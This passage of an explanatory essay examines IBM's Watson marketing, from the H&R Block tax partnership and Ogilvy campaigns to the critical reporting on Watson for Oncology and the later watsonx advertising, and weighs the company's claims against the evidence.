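InvestmentNews detected "a faint air of gimmickry", since most farmers would presumably tell their tax preparer that they farm. But it also saw how the screen could help. People forget to mention income, and many don't know that military service or selling some shares affects their taxes. A checklist that responds to the conversation might catch an omission and keep customers from getting bored while the preparer types.

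This was a modest job for what the commercial called one of the most powerful tools the species has created. The commercial made it sound grander by citing work in medicine, weather forecasting and education from other projects that IBM also called Watson, although Harbour's team did use some of the same language software that IBM supplied to oncologists and oil engineers. ArnoldIT's *Watson and Block* (2017) dismissed the arrangement as a "marketing play" for a search system.

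The company's other claims were hard to square with the screen too. Collins told AdExchanger that Watson could search a huge body of data on the spot and would not miss a single credit or deduction. In the same answer Collins conceded that the content was not so different from what the tax preparer could offer. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson business, said Watson could help with more obscure questions, such as whether a vet's bill for an emotional-support dog is deductible. (It is, Kenny said, if the owner can prove a medical need.)

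Training took about three months. Watson received decades of transcripts of preparers' conversations with customers, and about 250 tax professionals helped refine its suggestions. According to ETCentric's *IBM’s Watson Joins with H&R Block for Better Tax Preparation*, a summary of a New York Times report, Watson also received the 74,000 pages of the federal tax code. Kenny described machine learning more carefully than IBM's commercials usually did, telling Vanian, "It's not like it reads it automatically and it just knows it."

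H&R Block began testing the system in five offices in September 2016 and had extended the trial to 150 of its roughly 10,000 US offices by the launch. Both H&R Block and IBM called the technology a work in progress. Customers could not opt out, though H&R Block said it removed names and Social Security numbers before sending anything to IBM. H&R Block does not seem to have published any test of whether preparers with Watson found more deductions, or made fewer mistakes, than preparers without it.

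### What became of the partnership

The first season's results were mixed. H&R Block (2017) reported in April that returns prepared in its offices had fallen by 2.5 percent, a smaller decline than the year before. Returns filed through its online product, which did not use Watson, rose by 6.8 percent. The company credited the smaller decline in its offices to aggressive promotions and a stronger sales effort, and mentioned Watson as an addition.

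Cobb was more upbeat in June, saying in H&R Block's *HRB Q4 2017 Earnings Call* that customers' feedback on the new process had been very positive and that the share of office customers who came back had risen by nearly two percentage points, the best improvement in his six years there. Watson may have contributed to that, but H&R Block had also brought back free preparation of simple federal returns and started offering interest-free loans against tax refunds that season. About 1.1 million people had applied for a loan. Because these changes coincided, nobody could separate Watson's effect from the rest, and a comparison between the 150 trial offices and the others would have ended once every office had the screens.

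H&R Block's new chief executive, Jeff Jones, kept Watson and Hamm for the 2018 season. In the *HRB Q2 2018 Earnings Call* of December 2017, he said the company had been "extremely impatient, starting initiatives and then stopping them after one season." By then, H&R Block had added People Like Me, a feature that gave advice tailored to more than 120 occupations, from pet groomer to police officer.

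Three months later, in prepared remarks for H&R Block's *HRB Q3 2018 Earnings Call*, Jones praised People Like Me and its use of machine learning but did not mention Watson. The prepared remarks in the company's *HRB Q2 2019 Earnings Call*, from December 2018, covered the plans and partners for the coming season, again without mentioning Watson. These omissions do not establish whether or when the offices stopped using the software, but the company no longer boasted about Watson to investors.

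### The executives IBM wanted to reach

H&R Block needed to reach ordinary taxpayers. IBM had no product for them, and Ogilvy had aired the Dylan spot and its companions during football to reach people who buy technology for companies. The agency's entry for the launch campaign in the Cannes Lions (2016) archive says a second wave of spots followed during the playoffs. By day, the commercials ran on news channels that executives leave on for the stock prices, usually with the sound off. That was an odd place for a campaign built around a voice, since without captions those viewers would have seen only a celebrity and a glowing globe.

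Commercials during broadcasts like the Oscars reach millions of people who will never buy business software. For IBM that was partly waste, although Rubin welcomed the wide audience of the Oscars as a chance to show "clearly and simply, what Watson can do". Viewers who would never be customers could still pick up ideas about AI from the commercials.

### The claimed results

In its launch entry, Ogilvy reported almost 30 million YouTube views. It said that 84 percent of the decision makers who saw the ads wanted to visit IBM's website and 77 percent wanted to contact the company. IBM also rose from sixth to first as the preferred IT company, according to the entry, and its share price "rallied to beat the S&P by 390%". According to the Effie summary, which covers Watson's first five years, the work lifted IBM's new revenues by $900 million in a year.

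| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Almost 30 million YouTube views | How many were advertisements that IBM had paid to show |
| 84 percent wanted to visit the website, 77 percent to contact IBM | The number of people asked, and the answers of similar people who had not seen the ads |
| From sixth to first as preferred IT company | Who ran the ranking, and when |
| Shares beat the S&P by 390 percent | The start and end dates |
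| $900 million in added revenue | Which revenue, which year, and how fast it was already growing |

The share-price claim is the easiest to test. The figure seems to compare two rates of growth, which can make a small difference look large. If the S&P 500 index rose by 1 percent and IBM by 4.9 percent, IBM would have beaten it by 390 percent. The result also depends on the dates chosen. IBM's shares closed at about $149 when the campaign began in October 2015, fell to about $118 in February 2016 and were back at about $151 by the end of March. Over the whole period they gained less than 2 percent, while the index gained about 4 percent. Ogilvy could only have found a large advantage by starting the count later, and the word "rallied" suggests that it started near the February low. Even then, a share price reflects profits, dividends and market sentiment far more than a series of commercials.

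The revenue claim has a bigger problem, because IBM's total revenue was shrinking. In January 2017 the company reported its 19th consecutive quarter of decline, and the decline had begun more than three years before the Dylan spot. The $900 million, about 1 percent of IBM's annual revenue, must therefore refer to part of the business, probably the newer businesses that included Watson, which grew by 14 percent in the last quarter of 2016. Advertising may have helped them, but IBM was also buying companies and moving its sales staff toward these products. Ogilvy's summary includes no estimate of what these businesses would have earned without the campaign.

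The survey answers are more plausible, but people who remember an ad well enough to discuss it are often already interested in the company, and wanting to contact IBM is a much smaller step than signing a contract.

### "That quiz show robot"

Ogilvy's next campaign, "Watson in the World", was meant to show that Watson already worked with hundreds of companies in dozens of industries. *Watson in the world*, a page on nielswest.cargo.site by one of the campaign's creative directors, who also wrote copy for it, explains that IBM had Watson working on real business problems, "but most people still thought of him as 'that quiz show robot.'" The new spots covered fashion, health, training and *Sesame Street*, and the campaign also included a general "anthem" film.

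The remark cites no survey, and an agency has an incentive to describe a problem that its next campaign will solve. It also concerns "most people", while the Cannes figures concern executives, so both could be right. Still, it is striking that someone at Ogilvy said this after the commercials with Dylan, Fisher, Scott and others. A later Ogilvy entry in the archive of the marketing research service WARC describes a similar gap: people who had heard of Watson expected to find it in banking or finance and did not know that other industries could use it.

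## The cancer promise, the critics and the later use of the Watson name

IBM also promised help against cancer in the October 2015 launch campaign. In the third commercial, Watson talks with Annabelle, a girl who is about to turn seven. She says she can eat cake this year but couldn't last year because she was sick with cancer, and Watson tells her that it can help doctors identify treatments. IBM described the aim as "to outthink cancer, one patient at a time" in a caption quoted by 8Asians. Adweek reported that an actress played Annabelle.

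The spot was one of several on health. A month earlier, IBM had prepared a US Open tennis commercial in which Watson says "I'm helping doctors keep people healthy," according to MedCity News (2015). According to LoveTheWork, an Australian campaign called "Outthink Melanoma" put Watson's voice on the radio alongside three stories about the disease.

What Watson told Annabelle was literally true. IBM had been selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors, for about a year. But a healthy child makes a stronger impression than a list of treatments, and the slogan promised far more than the dialogue. The Creative Ham's *TBT*, a blog post about the campaign, took the advertised speed of 800 million pages per second to mean that Watson could help doctors find a cure faster, but the product did not look for cures. It was also an odd match for a six-year-old, because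 the cancers doctors trained it on included lung, breast, colon and bladder cancer, which children hardly ever get.

### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

In September 2017 STAT, a medical news site, published an investigation of the product, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The reporters, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and examined how hospitals from South Korea to Slovakia to Florida used the product. They also watched doctors train the software.

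At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, then clicked a button labeled "Ask Watson". The software showed its first choice of treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red. It also supplied journal articles to support its advice.

Watson's ranking of treatments came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. STAT called the system "essentially Memorial Sloan Kettering in a portable box." People who had seen the commercials might suppose that Watson had worked out the ranking from its reading, but the software looked up the articles as background, and the doctors had selected some of those too. It also did not learn from which patients had lived longest.

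The reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer, where three specialists had to tell five IBM engineers what Watson should recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. The surgeon said removing the bladder rarely cures such patients. The group also considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, but the software required an answer, so the doctors continued.

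Doctors elsewhere could not see this reasoning. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended a type of drug called a taxane for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. It cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there, and Kang couldn't find out why.

Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's lead trainers in New York, admitted to "a very unapologetic bias" toward the hospital's own methods. He argued that long experience was the next best thing to clinical trials, and that doctors who rarely see a certain cancer should be able to draw on it. Sharing that experience is a respectable purpose for a product, but IBM had promised more. One of its sales representatives said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, but STAT found that it created no new knowledge.

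IBM had not run a clinical trial. Most of the public research measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. A cancer surgeon's critique in Science-Based Medicine lists three such studies from a 2017 conference, and STAT describes an unpublished Danish one.

| Hospital | Type of cancer | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | Lung | 96% |
| | Rectal | 93% |
| | Colon | 81% |
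| Bumrungrad, Bangkok | Several types | 83% |
| Gil Medical Center, Incheon | High-risk colon | 73% |
| | Stomach | 43% |
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | Not given | About 33% |

IBM attributed the low figure for stomach cancer to differences between South Korean and New York treatment guidelines. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the figures partly measure how closely a hospital already followed New York practice. They do not show whether any patient did better. The Danish hospital decided not to buy the system.

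The best case for the product was a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists and whose doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson program at the Bangkok hospital, said the Mongolian patients now benefited from top-level expertise. Chen's company owned most of the Mongolian hospital, and IBM had not completed any study of the effect on patients. Still, advice from New York specialists could well be better than a general doctor's guess.

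### IBM's answers and the internal documents

IBM replied to STAT on the day of publication with a web page called "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts". On the page, IBM cited more than 50 hospitals, 14,000 patients and testimonials, and said there was "no question that we are having a positive impact", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*. Ross and Swetlitz note in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM’s Watson supercomputer* that IBM never asked STAT for a correction.

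Andrew Norden, who had just left his post as a deputy health chief at IBM, defended the lack of a trial by asking whether anybody had ever run one on parachutes. The comparison is poor because a parachute's effect is obvious, while doctors need trials to find out which of two cancer drugs works better.

In July 2018 the same reporters obtained internal IBM documents. The documents indicated that Watson for Oncology had been trained on hypothetical patients, although IBM executives had said publicly that it used real patients' data. They also indicated that it had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments (Advisory Board, 2018). IBM replied that it had improved the product, citing 11 software releases in a year, according to Healthcare Dive. By IBM's count, 230 hospitals were using it. Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* reported that John Kelly,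 the executive whose 2013 book had announced the era of cognitive computing, complained that press reports distorted and ignored facts.

Ross later said on Aventine's podcast *How IBM's Big Bet Failed* that the reporters never found a patient who had been harmed. There was always a doctor between the software and the treatment.

In *The Shaming of Watson*, Selanikio granted that IBM had built up expectations and that the product needed more testing, but he called it a "miracle of technology" that software could usually match an experienced oncologist's recommendation. That match is less impressive if experienced oncologists supplied the software's recommendations.

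### The end of the MD Anderson project

The most expensive known failure involved a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working on with IBM in 2012. It was supposed to read patients' records and the medical literature and recommend treatments at the bedside. The hospital spent $62 million before giving up, according to a public audit cited by The New York Times. About $39 million of this went to IBM, under a contract that had started at $2.4 million. IBM withdrew its support in September 2016, and the end of the partnership became public in February 2017.

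Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, mistakes and shorthand in doctors' notes, although the commercials presented reading as what it did best. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT. The hospital also switched to a new patient record system, which Watson could not use.

The auditors, however, mainly blamed the hospital's management. Officials had bypassed their own computer experts and broken purchasing rules. The auditors gave no opinion on whether the technology worked, and IBM stressed that the project was separate from Watson for Oncology. The $62 million is therefore a poor measure of Watson's quality, but after four years the hospital still had no tool ready to go beyond pilot tests.

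### The critics of 2017

In May 2017, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said on CNBC, "Watson is a joke, just to be completely honest," and added that IBM was excellent at selling to people who knew less than it did. MedCity News' *VC calls IBM Watson “a joke”* (2017) reports that he ranked Google and Amazon far ahead of everyone else. He also wrongly thought IBM had named Watson after the Sherlock Holmes character.

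IBM replied that Watson was "not a consumer gadget but the A.I. platform for real business", and that hospitals in six countries were using it. Palihapitiya conceded the next day that he should have chosen his words more carefully, but said IBM was "out-marketing" people with better products. Intellyx's *Is IBM Watson A 'Joke'?* points out that he had invested in some of those people's companies.

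Claudia Perlich, a data scientist who had worked at IBM's research center until 2010, made a milder criticism. She told the technology site Gizmodo that whatever Watson could do "you can probably get as freeware somewhere", as Science-Based Medicine quotes her. In 2021 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organization, compared Watson with the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard language tasks, such as picking out names or judging the sentiment of a sentence. Watson did as well as the others and sometimes better. By then it was competitive but not unique, which supports Perlich's criticism more than Palihapitiya's.

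Other critics mainly objected to the marketing. *Why Everyone Is Hating on IBM Watson* (pbokelly, 2017) quotes Gizmodo as writing that IBM had damaged its reputation with "overhyped marketing". Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT that the company "ought to quit trying to cure cancer" and had let its marketing run ahead of its product. He still wanted IBM to invest far more in Watson, and calculated that an effort on the scale of IBM's 1960s mainframe project would cost $137 billion.

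IBM told STAT that it had created the market for AI, and that Watson and its other new businesses had grown by more than $20 billion in three years. That total covers several businesses, and IBM did not publish Watson's sales, so the figure is little help in judging how Watson itself performed.

In June 2017, the journalist David Freedman accused IBM in MIT Technology Review of "choking on its own hype" but thought the technology still useful. He argued that most complaints, even those from MD Anderson, were reactions to IBM's optimism rather than to any particular flaw. He saw a larger problem in the shortage of suitable medical data, which held back everyone in the field. *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) reports an IBM spokeswoman's response that no serious person could conclude that Watson was not "working on some of the most significant issues in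 society today". Critics had mostly doubted Watson's results, not that it was working on such issues.

Three months later, STAT's findings made Freedman's distinction between bad marketing and good technology harder to maintain, at least for Watson for Oncology. The findings concerned the product's design as well as its image. If doctors at one hospital supplied the recommendations, more modest commercials would have made the advertising honest without reducing how often doctors in Denmark disagreed with the software.

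Some people at IBM had seen the problem early. Ferrucci, the lead researcher on the original machine, warned business colleagues that it might fail a second-grade reading test. They listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message," he told The New York Times. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a certain drug, but he said he was told he didn't understand.

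### What people believed about Watson

Isaac Kohane, who heads the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, saw the hype affect people's beliefs. He recalled on the Aventine podcast that when he described his own work on medical AI to graduate students and other professors, they asked, "What about Watson? It's solving the problem!" He told them that it wasn't even close and said, "They're making a lot of noise."

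It is striking that academics were misled. But Kohane was speaking years later and did not say how many people had asked or where they had got the idea. They could have got it from a commercial or from the news, much of which was as enthusiastic as the advertising. Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* suggested that the computer might "revolutionize the delivery of healthcare worldwide" and used the MD Anderson project as its example.

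IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care the company's "moon shot" on television. In 2018 she told Fox Business that "we will have treated" more than 100,000 patients, crediting IBM with the work of the doctors who used its software.

In February 2016, staff of the medical marketing magazine MM+M toured IBM's Watson showroom in New York, saw a demonstration of Watson for Oncology, and published a week of admiring articles. In 2021 the magazine admitted, under the heading "We Bought the Hype", that its staff had been "a bit too dazzled".

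Cancer doctors at the University of North Carolina had watched Watson play *Jeopardy!* and assumed it was an answer machine, according to The New York Times. As a result, they and IBM's engineers "talked past each other for about a year", said Norman Sharpless, who ran the cancer center.

Hospitals that bought the product also spread misconceptions about it. The head of a New Jersey hospital group told STAT that Watson drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. A surgeon at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". STAT also reported that hospitals used Watson to promote themselves, so even patients who had never seen an IBM commercial might have heard an exaggerated account of the software from a doctor.

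All of these sources repeated much the same message in the same years, so it is very difficult to isolate the effect of the commercials. The high awareness that Ogilvy reported after the quiz show doesn't help, since people can know the name without expecting Watson to cure cancer. A better test would be to ask similar people who had and had not seen the commercials what they thought Watson could do. Researchers would also have to ask about news coverage, because IBM's ads ran during programs whose viewers might follow business news more closely than other people.

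### From Watson to watsonx

By 2021 IBM had withdrawn Watson for Oncology and was selling Watson mainly as tools for office tasks and customer service. The commercials had changed too, with one promising to "automate the little things" and free companies for more important work. The New York Times, in its retrospective that July, called Watson a "sobering example" of hype and hubris. IBM described the earlier years as a learning journey and said it had 40,000 Watson customers, more than twice as many as four years before.

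IBM kept the Watson name. In 2023 it introduced watsonx, a platform for companies to build their own AI with foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Ogilvy's campaign that August used the slogan "watsonx your business". Jonathan Adashek, IBM's head of marketing, told Upgrade Magazine (2023) that the product was "trained on a company's own secured data". Ogilvy said the campaign's message was that it is important to use the right AI for each business. These claims were much plainer than "outthink cancer", and a customer could check some of them, though Adashek still spoke of "the transformative power of AI".

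In September 2025 IBM launched "Let's create smarter business", a campaign that addressed customers' disappointment with AI and used the voice of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton (IBM, 2025). Adashek said it would help "relieve the pressure of unmet expectations" (Marketech APAC, *IBM launches new brand campaign to spotlight enterprise AI adoption*). Its premise was that AI was everywhere but "the promised results are not" (shots, *Let’s create smarter business say IBM*). IBM had made many such promises in the 2010s, though by 2025 customers were disappointed with newer products from many companies.

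Two months later, the marketing agency Transmission (2025) released a documentary celebrating the publicity around the *Jeopardy!* match. In EMARKETER's *IBM revisits 2011 AI 'Jeopardy!' win to capture B2B demand*, the former IBM brand chief John Iwata said that people want AI to do what it can't, and that "immature technology companies are not disciplined enough to correct that thinking." Ferrucci's account suggests that older companies can have the same problem, since IBM was about a century old when its business staff ignored a correction.

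Elsewhere Watson has become a standard warning. In a September 2017 email forwarded in *Re Exposé of IBM Watson* (Farber, 2017), the computer scientist Jordan Pollack called it "just the first snow flurries of the coming AI winter", but that winter did not come. According to LA School Report, an IBM team spent five years on a Watson tutor that had almost no effect on learning, partly because many students typed "IDK" ("I don't know") or stopped answering. Gary Marcus, the host of the Aventine podcast and a prominent critic of AI companies, presented the cancer story as a reason to distrust corporate hype in general.

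Watson for Oncology repeated its trainers' preferences, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large language model can do for a cancer patient. The tutor is a closer parallel to newer AI, because students can ignore software however good it is. Marcus's lesson about hype applies whatever the technology, since any company can advertise a medical product before testing whether it helps patients.

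Ogilvy's last campaign for IBM, "Not Our AI Reality", appeared in April 2026. It shows business leaders trapped in absurd alternative worlds where AI brings only complexity and expense, until a colleague brings them back and they find that IBM's system is already working, according to Ads of the World's *Not Our AI Reality* (2026). The Oscars campaign had used the same device ten years earlier, with Watson as the one sensible machine among ridiculous robots, but it made fun of people's fear of AI rather than AI that didn't deliver.

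Ogilvy then declined to compete for the account, ending its 32-year relationship with IBM, according to The Stable's *Ogilvy’s Not Our AI Reality concludes a 32 year relationship with IBM*. IBM gave the work to agencies owned by Stagwell, a rival advertising group. Adashek said IBM wanted to move faster and more flexibly, according to The Stable's *IBM leaves Ogilvy for Stagwell*. The new agencies were to continue "Let's create smarter business", and their first advertisements were due in August 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Stagwell lands IBM creative as 32-year Ogilvy era ends*.
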